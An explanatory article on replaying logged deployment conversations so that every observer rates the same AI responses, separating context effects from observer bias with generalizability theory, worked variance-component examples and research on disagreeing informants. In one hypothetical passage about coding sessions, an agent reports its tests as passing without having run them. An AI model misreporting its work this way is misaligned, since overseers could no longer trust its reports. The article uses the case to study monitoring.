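# Replaying logged deployment inputs so that every observer rates the same AI behaviour

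## Why observers of a deployed AI system disagree, and what rating the same items adds

The people and programs that observe an AI system in use often describe it differently, and one common reason is that they have watched different episodes. Replaying logged inputs helps compare their reports by giving every observer the same sample of what the system received in real use, such as a customer's complaint or a programmer's request to fix a bug. This separates differences between the situations from differences between the observers.

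A deployed AI system has many observers, meaning people or programs that report on or rate its behaviour, and hardly any of them see a representative sample of all of it. Users see their own conversations. Operators, the businesses that build products on a model, see their own product's traffic. Auditors see the cases they request or are given, and automated monitors (often language models themselves) receive whatever traffic engineers route to them.

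### Conflicting reports about one system

In August 2025 some users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained that its answers had got worse. By the end of the month the complaints had multiplied, while other users still saw normal performance. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in its servers. One bug sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users sent to a wrong server tended to be sent there again, so one person could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague got none, and both would be reporting accurately. The company's own evaluations did not detect the problem, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have shown it.

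Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes, made on March 4, March 26 and April 16, each affecting a different subset of users. The second had a bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, after which the model kept losing its earlier reasoning and seemed forgetful. Staff could not reproduce the complaints at first. Two unrelated experiments made this harder, as one ran only inside the company and the other hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

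In both cases the situations turned out to differ, but at first Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Some users are fussier than others, and a user's mood can affect their feedback. Contradictory reports therefore look much the same whether the system is behaving inconsistently or users are judging it inconsistently.

The log might settle this. A log of one model call can hold the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the user's messages, any call the model made to an outside tool, the tool's result and the model's reply. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The record contains the question, the model's call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the argument,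 the result (rainy, 57°F) and the reply the user received. The standard makes recording this content opt-in, so an operator can easily have a record that a call took place but none of its text.

Reports from users are even patchier. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes collecting such reports systematically, notes that a report may not include enough "state" to reproduce the problem. One of its examples is a complaint that over two weeks a model has been telling the reporter's partner that they are a "chosen one". The complaint is serious, but researchers can't replay the conversations without the transcripts.

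### Items, contexts and observers

An item is what an observer rates, usually one response, or a whole session if the system is an agent that works through many steps. The context is the deployment setting the item comes from, such as customer support or internal coding. A context effect is a real difference in the system's behaviour between two settings. Observer bias is when one observer consistently rates the same items higher or lower than other observers do. "Bias" here means only that two observers differ, and either or neither may be right.

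Context can change a model's behaviour even when nothing is broken. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which two medical products run identical model weights. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first product passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about medical history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. An auditor of the first product would call the model hasty and an auditor of the second would call it careful, although the weights are the same. Anthropic's April 16 change, which added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short, is a measured case on a smaller scale. When engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time to see what each did, Anthropic found a 3% drop on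 one evaluation.

Observer bias is just as common. Two reviewers with the same guidelines can differ over how much unrequested information an answer must include to count as candid. If each reviewer has seen only one setting, it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from this bias and how much from differences in the AI's behaviour.

### Two ratings and three explanations

Take a made-up case. Observer A reviews customer-support chats and gives the system an average of 8 out of 10 for candour. Observer B reviews coding sessions and gives it 4. A manager who reads both reports will probably conclude that the system is less candid when it writes code. Here is everything the manager knows:

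| | Support chats | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 8 | ? |
| Observer B | ? | 4 |

Suppose first that the manager is right and the two observers have identical standards. Each would then give the support chats 8 and the coding sessions 4. (Italics mark the cells that nobody has observed.)

| | Support chats | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 8 | *4* |
| Observer B | *8* | 4 |

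Now suppose that the system is equally candid everywhere and B is simply a much harsher judge:

| | Support chats | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 8 | *8* |
| Observer B | *4* | 4 |

Or the truth lies halfway, with the system somewhat less candid in coding and B somewhat harsher:

| | Support chats | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Observer A | 8 | *6* |
| Observer B | *6* | 4 |

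All three tables are consistent with the two reports, but they call for different responses. The first is a reason to fix the coding product, the second to go over the guidelines with A and B, and the third to do some of each.

The algebra is short. Let *c* be how much higher the system scores on support chats than on coding sessions, whoever is rating, and let *o* be how much more generous A is than B, whatever they are rating. The two reports give

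8 − 4 = *c* + *o*

which is one equation with two unknowns. The tables above are the solutions (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), and there are many more. Nothing even requires both numbers to be positive. With *c* = 6 and *o* = −2, A would give the coding sessions 2 and B would give the support chats 10. A would then be the *harsher* observer, and the coding product would be in worse shape than either report suggests.

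More data of the same kind does not help. If A reads ten thousand support chats and B reads ten thousand coding sessions, the manager can measure the gap more precisely, as 4.0 instead of "about 4", but still can't tell how much of it comes from the context and how much from the observer. Statisticians say that context and observer are confounded.

Filling in a missing cell helps. Suppose A reads B's coding sessions and gives them 6. A is 2 points above B on the same sessions, so *o* = 2, and A's own ratings fall by 2 between settings, so *c* = 2. That is enough if the two effects simply add up, but they may not. B might be strict about code and relaxed about customer service, perhaps because B is a programmer. If the effects add up, B should give the support chats 6, and the only way to check is to have B read them. If B gives them 8, the observers agree about support and disagree about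 coding, so no single number describes how harsh B is.

Replay is a way to fill those cells. In its simplest form it needs no new run of the model at all, since A and B can just swap recordings. Other forms have a model respond again to logged material. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for instance, keep the opening of a logged conversation and have a model write the next response. (Their purpose was to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, which is a different use of the same machinery.)

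### Crossed and nested designs

A design is crossed when every observer rates every item, and fully crossed when no rating is missing. It is nested when each observer rates only items from their own context. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), illustrates a crossed design with a clinical skills exam in which the same two experts rated every student at each of five stations. Monitoring of deployed AI is usually nested by default, because teams read the logs from their own work, as when a support team reads support chats.

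The 2×2 example has what the module calls "the problem of one", a phrase from the measurement theorist Robert Brennan. If the data contain only one condition of something that could vary (here, one observer per context), at least two effects cannot be separated.

Hiring more observers, say three per team, would show how much the reviewers within each team differ. The gap between the support and coding teams would still mix differences in the AI's behaviour with differences between reviewers, unless reviewers were assigned to teams at random. With random assignment and enough reviewers, both teams would have similar numbers of harsh and lenient people. But firms have good reason to give coding sessions to people who can read code, and those people may well share a view of what candour about code requires.

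Even after a full replay, items remain nested within contexts, because a support chat cannot also be a coding session. But replay crosses observers with items, so every observer rates items from both contexts, which is enough for the example.

### Generalizability theory

The idea of planning ratings so that the sources of disagreement can be separated comes from educational testing. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 as generalizability theory, and Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard reference. The older approach, classical test theory, treated a score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error by source and estimates how much of the variance in scores each source accounts for. These amounts are called variance components.

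NCME gives a worked example in which 100 people each write essays on four prompts and two raters mark everything. The components come out like this:

| Source of the spread in scores | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Some people write better than others | .25 |
| Some people do better on particular prompts | .15 |
| Everything left over | .12 |
| Some prompts are harder than others | .06 |
| Raters favour particular writers | .04 |
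| One rater is harsher overall | .02 |
| Raters are harsher on particular prompts | .00 |

The total is .64, so raters' overall harshness accounts for about 3% of the spread. Finding gentler raters would therefore waste an examiner's budget. Adding prompts would help far more, because a person's performance depends a lot on which prompt they get.

If the examiner in the same example uses a nested design, giving each prompt its own pair of raters, the variance from raters favouring particular writers (.04) merges with the residual variance (.12) into a single component of .16. The examiner can then no longer tell how much came from each source. For this reason, the module generally recommends a fully crossed design for the study that estimates the components, even if a cheaper nested one follows later.

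Researchers have recently applied the theory to AI evaluation. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, treats AI models as the test-takers, benchmark questions as the items, and people or language models as the raters. It notes that a study's design determines which questions its data can answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) crosses AI systems with items, judges and repeated runs. It uses three runs per cell because a single run can't distinguish a real quirk of one system on one item from chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) has several language models score the same essays repeatedly in a fully crossed design, and treats the models just as a testing agency would treat human markers.

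These studies start from a benchmark or a set of essays, so the researcher controls the items and can easily have every observer rate all of them. In deployment, the items are already divided by setting, and each setting has its own observers.

### Informants who disagree about one person

Psychologists have had that harder version of the problem for decades, because the people who know someone well usually know them from one part of life. David Kenny, a social psychologist, published a model in 1991 of when judges of the same person will agree. As Malloy, Albright and colleagues (1997), in *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups*, summarise it, agreement depends on six things:

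- acquaintance, the number of the person's acts that a judge has seen
- overlap, the extent to which the judges saw the *same* acts
- shared meaning, or how similarly they interpret a given act
- consistency, or how stable the person's behaviour is from act to act
- extraneous information, anything the judge goes by other than the acts
- communication between the judges

The list also applies to observers of an AI system, with little change. A vendor's reputation is extraneous information, and reviewers who read one another's reports are communicating. When observers swap recordings, overlap reaches its maximum for the sampled items, so any remaining disagreement about those items can't come from having seen different behaviour.

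Malloy and colleagues, including Kenny, ran the opposite experiment, with no overlap between groups of observers. They recruited 31 people and had each name three relatives, three friends and three coworkers, which gave 279 informants. No informant had ever interacted with anyone from the person's other two groups, or seen the person with them. Everyone rated the members of their own group on ten-point scales, such as "shy" to "outgoing" and "late" to "on time". Members of the same group agreed fairly well, and real differences between the people they rated accounted for 30% to 34% of the variation in ratings. Agreement between groups was much weaker. After a correction for unreliable measurement, the correlation between how two groups saw the same person averaged .19 for coworkers and family, .41 for friends and coworkers, and .44 for family and friends. If people came across identically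 in every group, these correlations would be 1.

Malloy and colleagues concluded that people behave differently in different company. They may well be right, but their data have the same gaps as the first of the three tables, and they filled the missing cells by assumption. Relatives and coworkers could also attach different meanings to the same act. Malloy and colleagues judged this unlikely because their informants were so alike, but they could not test it with their data because relatives and coworkers never judged the same episode.

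The typical size of the gap between groups remains unclear. Malloy and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Funder, Kolar and Blackman that found a similar pattern. Judgments of a person correlated at about .44 between judges who knew the person from the same context, and at about .25 between judges who knew the person from different contexts. But Kenny (2021), in an online summary of research on consensus, reports a master's thesis that gathered 142 correlations between the impressions of different types of acquaintance (roommates, friends, coworkers and family) and found an average of .73.

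Kenny's later, revised model predicts that seeing the same acts has only a small effect on how much judges' overall impressions agree. The terms that Kenny (2021) lists on a companion page show why. As each judge sees more acts, what two judges agree on about any one act matters less, and with very many acts it drops out. That is reassuring if both judges see the same mix of situations, but the model has no separate term for the situation. Anything common to the acts one judge sees, beyond what other judges also see, counts as that judge's private opinion. If a coworker has only ever seen the person at the office, this "opinion" would include how the person really behaves there, so the model still confounds context with observer.

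Research on children comes closest to a replay, because psychologists have observed the children's behaviour in the laboratory. *Parent-teacher discrepancies in externalizing behavior predicting social skills development in middle childhood* cites several meta-analyses that found low agreement between parents and teachers about which children are aggressive or defiant. It notes that researchers increasingly interpret the gap as a sign that children act differently at home and at school. *Linking informant discrepancies to observed variations in young children's disruptive behavior* tested this interpretation by observing 327 preschoolers with a parent and with an examiner. Some children were disruptive only with the parent and some only with the examiner. Parents were more likely to report problems in the first group, and teachers in the second. A good part of the disagreement therefore reflected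 real differences in how children behaved in different settings.

Yet observer bias also occurs in the same field. Mothers with depressive symptoms report more problems in their children, perhaps because depression distorts the mother's view or because it makes her better at noticing problems. *Does Mother–Child Interaction Mediate the Relation Between Maternal Depressive Symptoms and Children's Mental Health Problems?* leans towards distortion, because the children of these mothers did not themselves report more depressive symptoms. That comparison is weak evidence, since mother and child were not rating the same events and children may leave things out.

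*Convergent validity of and bias in maternal reports of child emotion* (2012) compared different observers' ratings of the same events. 190 children aged 3 to 6 went through ten laboratory tasks designed to provoke emotions. After each task, the mother and an untrained observer rated the child's happiness, surprise, fear, sadness and anger, and trained coders later rated the same emotions from videotape. The mothers' ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with those of the observers and coders. The mothers' psychiatric history and personality predicted their ratings even after the researchers controlled for the coders' and observers' ratings. For some emotions, these factors were more strongly related to the mother's report than the child's observable behaviour was.

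A mother has seen her child on other occasions for years, while the coders had only the tape, so some of what a mother's ratings added may have been knowledge of the child. Such knowledge less naturally explains why the ratings varied with her own personality.

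## What each kind of replay holds fixed, and which effects it separates

In re-rating, each observer reads the logged response and the conversation that led up to it, and nobody runs the model again. The behaviour is fixed, so only the judgments can vary. Trained coders rated the children's emotions from videotape in the same way, without the children repeating the tasks.

Researchers still have to decide how much of the record to show observers, especially when the AI is an agent. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests agents on questions about sensor data from buildings. It keeps the messages and tool results of 1,125 finished runs so that a fixed program can rescore them without rerunning the agent. Of 216 runs that failed the full scoring, 123 had passed the check on the final answer but failed for other reasons, such as querying the wrong sensor or skipping a step. An observer who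 reads only final answers and one who reads whole sessions would therefore disagree about more than half of the 216 failed runs even if they applied identical standards, so both need to see the same material.

Regeneration keeps the logged conversation up to a chosen point (the prefix) and has a model write a new reply. Williams and colleagues choose that point by picking user messages at random from recent traffic. The new reply can differ from the logged one because language models usually choose their words partly at random, or because a different model is replying. The replay stops after this reply, so it does not show how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues call this a single-turn approximation and report that simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments.

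An agent's task usually takes more than one reply, so re-execution rebuilds the starting state, such as a copy of a code repository from just before a bug fix, and lets the agent work through to the end. Only the starting state is fixed. The agent may then open different files or call different tools, and the tools' results may come from live systems, the log or a simulator, so two runs of the same task can end very differently. The digital bank Nubank uses a similar set-up to test its customer-service agents before release, although the conversations are simulated, not logged. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes the set-up, in which the agent decides which tools to call and in what order, and stateful tools return made-up results in the correct format.

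| | Re-rating | Regeneration | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The logged response and its prefix | The logged prefix | The task and a rebuilt starting state |
| What stays fixed | Everything the system did | The conversation before the new response | The starting state |
| What may vary | The judgments | The next response and the judgments | Every step the agent takes, its tools' results and the judgments |
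| What the ratings describe | What the system did | How a system tends to reply | How a system tends to carry out a task |

The last row matters most when something has gone wrong. In August 2025, a bug was sending some Claude users to the wrong servers. Regenerating their conversations on healthy servers would mostly have produced normal answers, so the users who complained would have looked like harsh judges. Re-rating the logged answers would have shown every observer the bad ones.

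Re-rating can't test a model that nobody has deployed, and a single logged response may be a fluke. Nubank's simulations caught failed tool calls and a server configuration that lacked the component for reading the agent's tool calls. Older logs don't contain the problems that a new configuration like this introduces.

### The terms of a rating

Generalizability theory treats a score as a sum of effects. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, writes the score of an essay as an overall mean plus effects for the person, the essay prompt, the rater and each combination of these. For replayed AI behaviour the sum is:

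rating = overall mean + context + prompt + response + observer + observer-by-context + observer-by-prompt + residual

If observers are rating candour out of 10, the terms mean the following:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | The average over all contexts, prompts, responses and observers |
| Context | How far the system's candour in this setting is above or below that average |
| Prompt (within context) | How far answers to this prompt tend to be above or below others from the same setting |
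| Response (within prompt) | How this answer compares with others the system might have given to the same prompt |
| Observer | How generous this observer is in general |
| Observer-by-context | How much more generous this observer is in this setting than elsewhere |
| Observer-by-prompt | How much more generous this observer is about this prompt than about others in the setting |
| Residual | Everything else, such as an observer's reaction to one particular answer, or a bad afternoon |

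In the earlier example with two observers, *c* was the difference between two context terms and *o* the difference between two observer terms.

The context term combines the effects of the operator's system prompt, who the users are, and what they want, all of which differ between support chats and coding sessions. Regeneration can partly separate these effects, since a researcher can keep the user's message and swap in another operator's system prompt. Re-rating can't, because the log contains each message only with its original system prompt.

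Each design leaves some terms merged:

| Design | Effects it estimates separately | Effects that stay merged |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports, one observer per context | None | Context with observer and observer-by-context; prompt with response, observer-by-prompt and residual |
| Re-rating, one logged response per prompt | Context, observer, observer-by-context | Prompt with response; observer-by-prompt with residual |
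| Regeneration, several responses per prompt | All of them | Within the residual, an observer's reaction to one answer with that observer's inconsistency |
| Re-execution, several runs per task | All of them, with "task" for prompt and "run" for response | The same, and also the agent's own randomness with changes in its surroundings |

Regenerating only one response per prompt, like re-rating the logged response, cannot separate the effect of the prompt from random variation in the model's answers. An answer may score badly because the prompt is hard or because the model happened to produce a worse answer than usual.

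Adding more prompts does not solve this problem. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, describes testing organisations that call their essay scoring highly reliable because two raters agree closely in repeated analyses, each with a different essay question. Each analysis mixes a person's general writing ability with how well that question suited them, and averaging the analyses does not separate the two. Brennan's remedy is a side study, possibly quite small, in which each person answers at least two questions. Someone re-rating logs could similarly regenerate a few responses to some of the prompts.

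The merging matters if the researcher wants to predict how the system will treat the next customer with the same question, because luck then has to be taken out. To describe how the system treated these particular customers, the researcher can use the logged responses even if luck played a part, since those are what the customers got.

### From mean squares to components

Suppose a researcher takes 100 prompts from support chats, regenerates 3 responses to each, and has 4 observers rate all of them, for a total of 1,200 ratings. All the prompts come from one context, so the context terms drop out. Suppose also that there is no observer-by-prompt interaction, meaning that an observer who is half a point generous on one prompt is equally generous on every other.

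The estimates start from three mean squares, which are measures of spread at different levels:

- MS(prompts) = 12 × the sum of (prompt's average − overall average)² ÷ 99
- MS(responses) = 4 × the sum of (response's average − its prompt's average)² ÷ 200
- MS(residual) = the sum of (rating − response's average − observer's average + overall average)² ÷ 897

The multipliers 12 and 4 are the numbers of ratings in each average. The divisors are the degrees of freedom, which are, in order, 100 − 1, 100 × (3 − 1) and (300 − 1) × (4 − 1).

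Say the mean squares come to 3.20, 0.80 and 0.40. None of the first two can be read directly as a component, because noise works its way upwards. Even if all three responses to a prompt were equally candid, their averages would differ a little because the observers are inconsistent. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give the expected values for this design. With P, R and E for the prompt, response and residual components, they are:

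- MS(residual) estimates E
- MS(responses) estimates E + 4R
- MS(prompts) estimates E + 4R + 12P

Subtracting each line from the one below it gives the components:

- E = 0.40
- R = (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ 4 = 0.10
- P = (3.20 − 0.80) ÷ 12 = 0.20

With *m* responses per prompt and *k* observers, the general formulas are R = (MS(responses) − MS(residual)) ÷ *k* and P = (MS(prompts) − MS(responses)) ÷ *mk*.

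Taking square roots converts the variances from squared points to rating points. Prompts typically move a rating by about 0.45 of a point, chance variation in the response by about 0.32, and the residual by about 0.63. With only one response per prompt, the researcher would have found a single variance component of about 0.30 and could not have known that a third of it came from chance variation in the response.

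The observers also have a variance component. If their average ratings on these chats are 7.0, 7.0, 7.5 and 6.5, they differ from the panel's mean by 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The average of the squared differences is 0.125, and correcting for noise in the observers' averages lowers this by about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues ran this analysis on real ratings. Five models each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark, ten times, and the same five models judged all the answers. For GPT-5.2's answers, the components were 0.63 for the question, 0.08 for the response, 0.34 for the judge and 0.56 for the residual. The choice of judge therefore mattered about four times as much as which of the ten answers the judge read.

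The estimated response component was exactly zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this does not mean all ten answers were equally good. The formula subtracts one mean square from another, so it can give a negative number. Because a variance cannot be negative, Zhu and colleagues follow the usual convention of replacing negative estimates with zero.

### When observers react differently to particular prompts

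Assuming no observer-by-prompt interaction is risky. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 items from a safety benchmark were safe or unsafe, repeating each classification under different instructions and settings for a total of 50,760 calls. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, more than any other source. The judges disagreed about which items were safe, not about the overall rate of "safe" classifications. Across the four kinds of task in the study, the interaction's share of the variance ranged from 13% to 44%.

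Weak judges do not seem to be the reason, since in a smaller follow-up the share was higher for three leading models (60.6%) than for the original mixed group (23.8%). The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because 94% of the items were safe and a different statistical model for yes-or-no ratings put the main study's figure at 87% instead of 44%. Each of Messing's items paired a prompt with a response, so the figure does not show whether judges disagreed about certain topics or certain answers.

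The design with 100 prompts can separate an observer's reaction to a prompt from their reaction to a particular answer, because each observer rates three answers to every prompt. If observer B is unusually hard on all three answers to a prompt about refunds, the cause is probably the prompt, but if B is hard on only one, the cause is more likely that answer or B's state of mind when rating it.

To measure this, the researcher splits the residual mean square into a part for observer-by-prompt combinations and a remainder. Suppose these come to 0.80 and 0.20. (They pool back to 0.40, because the remainder has about twice as many degrees of freedom and so counts twice as heavily.) Let I be the observer-by-prompt component. If the four observers are a sample of the people who might have done the job, the expected values become:

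- MS(remainder) estimates E
- MS(observer-by-prompt) estimates E + 3I
- MS(responses) estimates E + 4R
- MS(prompts) estimates E + 4R + 3I + 12P

To get P, the researcher now subtracts two mean squares and adds the remainder back, since subtracting both takes E away twice. The estimators in Brennan's 1992 module have the same pattern. Here P = (3.20 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.20) ÷ 12 = 0.15, and the full results are:

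| Component | Assuming no interaction | Estimating the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Response | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Observer-by-prompt | – | 0.20 |
| Residual | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both columns use the same 1,200 ratings and have the same total of 0.70. But in the first column prompts matter twice as much as luck, and in the second the two matter equally. A team that believed the first column might rewrite its instructions for difficult prompts, when making the system's answers more consistent would help just as much.

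This could also affect the zeros that Zhu and colleagues found. They put every interaction into the residual, and in their formula a larger residual means a smaller response component. Claude Sonnet 4.6's residual was 0.83. If half of that came from judges reacting differently to particular questions, the formula would understate the response component by about 0.08, which is as large as the whole component for GPT-5.2. Some of the stronger models' apparent consistency may therefore come from putting every interaction into the residual.

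Re-rating has only one response per prompt, so this split isn't available. Observers can rate the same response twice to separate a stable reaction to an item from inconsistency, but people may remember their first rating. Language models have no such memory between calls, but the software around them can produce the same result. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeat judgments were at first byte-for-byte identical because the service relaying the requests was returning stored copies of earlier replies. Checking the response identifiers revealed that the judges' apparent consistency came from these copies.

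### Which observer is right

Now suppose the same four observers also rate 100 prompts from coding sessions, again with three responses each. Their averages are:

| Observer | Support chats | Coding sessions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| All four | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

C rates half a point higher than A in every setting. B agrees with A on support but rates coding 2 points lower, which is an observer-by-context interaction. With 300 responses in each setting, this interaction is unlikely to be due to chance.

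B's disagreement with the other three observers does not show that B is biased against the coding product. B, the programmer of the group, may have noticed that the agent reports its tests as passing without having run them, while the other three took its word. B may also be marking down clumsy code under the heading of candour. Either explanation would fit this table. If the group had been three programmers and one layperson, the layperson would have been the one who disagreed with the rest, even though the system was the same.

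The arithmetic can't detect a bias that all the observers share, because it measures each observer against the panel's average. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own judges, whose shared bias would go into the overall mean, where comparing judges can't reveal it. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the general point with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. Similarly, if all four observers fail to notice the tests that never ran, their ratings will agree but share the same error.

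An observer's leniency in one setting also does not predict its leniency in another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of Zhu and colleagues' five judges on MT-Bench, where it scored every model above the panel's average, but it was among the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations. Judges also tended to favour their own answers. On MindEval's five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every other model's sessions below the panel's average and its own 0.41 points above it. So when regeneration brings in a new model, corrections for observer bias estimated from the old model's responses may no longer fit, particularly if the new model is related to one of the judges.

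Disagreement between raters can help an investigator choose which items to check. Messing compared language-model judges with the majority view of nine human raters on 50 responses about political institutions. The more the judgments of a response varied across models and settings, the less often they matched the human majority (a correlation of −0.68). An investigator with time to check only twenty of the coding sessions should probably start with those on which B and the other raters differ most, and find out from the logs whether the tests ran. The logs are evidence independent of the ratings, which is what would be needed to decide between B and the others.

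Psychologists who study informants disagree about how to treat such differences. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, a critique of one statistical approach to disagreement about children's mental health, objects that most research has looked for rater bias. It argues that researchers usually ask several people because each knows something the others do not, and that the evidence mostly points away from measurement error as the source of their disagreements. That is a fair reason not to average away B's disagreement with the other raters. It applies less well to a replay in which everyone has read the same transcripts, though B still has programming knowledge that the others lack.

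The interaction also limits how precisely we can estimate the difference between the two contexts. The four gaps average 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so the standard error is 1.0 ÷ √4 = 0.5 if these observers are treated as a sample from a larger group. Even ten thousand more prompts would not reduce that error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* derives the same result for benchmarks, where AI systems take the place of contexts and the error from judges' disagreement about which system is better shrinks only as judges are added. On MT-Bench questions scored by a single judge, no number of questions raised reliability to the conventional standard of 0.8.

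### Comparing original reports with crossed ratings

Observer A rated the support chats 8 in the first report, before any replay, and 7.0 in the crossed ratings. The same person judged the same product both times, so observer bias in the ordinary sense can't explain the one-point drop.

A may have seen different chats, such as mostly ones that customers praised, while a random sample includes the rest. A may also have changed what the system did, since a user who writes clear, patient questions tends to get better answers than the average customer. In a replay, A's messages are part of the prefix and every observer reads the answers to them, so the messages' influence is attributed to the prompt instead of to A.

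Psychologists face this problem whenever the rater is also a participant. *German Parents and Educators of Two to Four-Year-Old Children as Informants* describes a meta-analysis in which Achenbach and colleagues found correlations of 0.60 between informants in similar roles and 0.28 between informants in different ones. They concluded that whether a child shows some behaviours depends on both the setting and how the rater and child interact.

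The social relations model is a standard tool for such data. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* describes it for groups in which everyone judges everyone else. Each judgment is the sum of an overall mean, the judge's general tendency, how others generally see the person being judged, and a "relationship effect" specific to that pair. If Ann likes Bob more than the first three terms predict, Bob may be nicer to Ann than to other people, or Ann may be biased in his favour. Showing a replay of Bob's behaviour to Ann and to strangers would detect only Ann's bias.

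In a study of depressed mothers, *Dysphoria-related bias in maternal ratings of children* (1999), Youngstrom and colleagues showed 137 mothers videotapes of their own child and of another child doing a frustrating task. The mothers had no history with the other child, which removed their influence on that child. Their low mood had a small but significant association with how they described the other child. For their own children, mood improved the prediction of the mothers' ratings by roughly 10% after the researchers allowed for independent judges' ratings.

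Baumann, Pelham and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of maternal depressive symptomatology on ratings of children with ADHD*, kept the live meeting but scripted the child's side. Mothers of boys with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) spent time with unfamiliar boys who were acting out either ADHD or ordinary behaviour, and then rated them. Forty-four of the mothers had a history of clinical depression, and their ratings did not differ significantly from the other mothers' ratings. The two studies recruited different families and measured depression differently, so it's hard to say why only one found a bias. Anyone planning a replay should therefore measure their own observers' bias rather than rely on an estimate from elsewhere.

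A's missing point can be broken down further if there is a record of which chats A had seen before writing the report. A re-rates those chats one at a time, without looking at the old report:

| What A is judging | A's score |
|---|---|
| The support product, in the original report | 8.0 |
| The chats behind that report, re-rated one by one | 7.6 |
| A random sample of support chats | 7.0 |

The drop from 8.0 to 7.6 compares ratings of the same episodes. It may reflect memory lapses, the difference between an overall impression and an average of single ratings, a change in A's standards since then, or things A knew that are not in the transcript, such as whether the customer's refund arrived. The drop from 7.6 to 7.0 reflects which chats A saw, whether because A chose them or because A helped to shape them. Both sets should consist of logged responses, because if the random sample contains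 regenerated ones, the second drop will also include the effect of regeneration.

With enough observers, a researcher can also test what predicts the gap, as *Convergent validity of and bias in maternal reports of child emotion* does with the mothers' own traits. For AI systems, the predictors might be how long an observer has used the product or whether they work for the company that sells it.

A gap of zero doesn't rule out effects on the original report, because opposing effects can cancel out. B gave the coding sessions 4 in the original report, and B's crossed rating is also 4.0. B may have seen a typical set of sessions. But colleagues may instead have forwarded only the failures to B, which would lower the original report, while B's knowledge that most of the code worked in the end would raise it.

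Choice and influence are the hardest pair to separate, because the log contains only the conversations that took place. Separating them requires a new experiment in which the company randomly assigns support tasks to A and to other users, and observers rate all the chats without knowing who took part. With enough tasks, A and the other users get a similar mix of easy and hard ones, so any remaining difference between their chats comes from how A deals with the system.

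## Sampling logs and restoring the context they leave out

Observers who rate the same items can be compared with one another even if the items were poorly chosen. To draw conclusions about the AI system, however, the items must represent the deployment traffic, and a model that writes new responses must have the same context it had in deployment.

### Drawing the items and weighting them

The simplest method, which Williams and colleagues use, gives every user turn (a single message from a user) the same chance of selection. A conversation with forty user messages therefore has forty times as many chances of being sampled as a conversation with one. This works for estimating what share of responses are bad, but it can give a few people a lot of influence. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages in all,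 and two of the ten people account for 73% of the messages. To learn what a typical user experiences, a researcher would sample users first and then a few turns from each.

Uniform sampling also finds few examples of anything rare. In a random sample of the companion messages, only 3.4% needed context from outside the current thread, which left 40 examples to study. Behnam and colleagues therefore added a second sample enriched with such messages, but used only the random sample to estimate how common these messages are. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) studied a rarer event, a verified conversion such as a sale, which occurred in only 319 of 59,316 customer conversations. Its sample of 60 conversations included 25 with conversions, so conversions made up 42% of the sample but about 0.5% of the logs.

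The same thing happens with contexts. Suppose that 95% of a system's traffic is support chats and 5% is coding sessions. A uniform sample of 200 prompts would include about 10 from coding, so the researcher draws 100 from each context instead, as in the earlier example with four observers. Here are two of those observers again, with two ways of averaging:

| Observer | Support chats | Coding sessions | Simple average | Weighted to traffic |
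|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.95 |
| B | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.85 |
| All four | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 6.93 |

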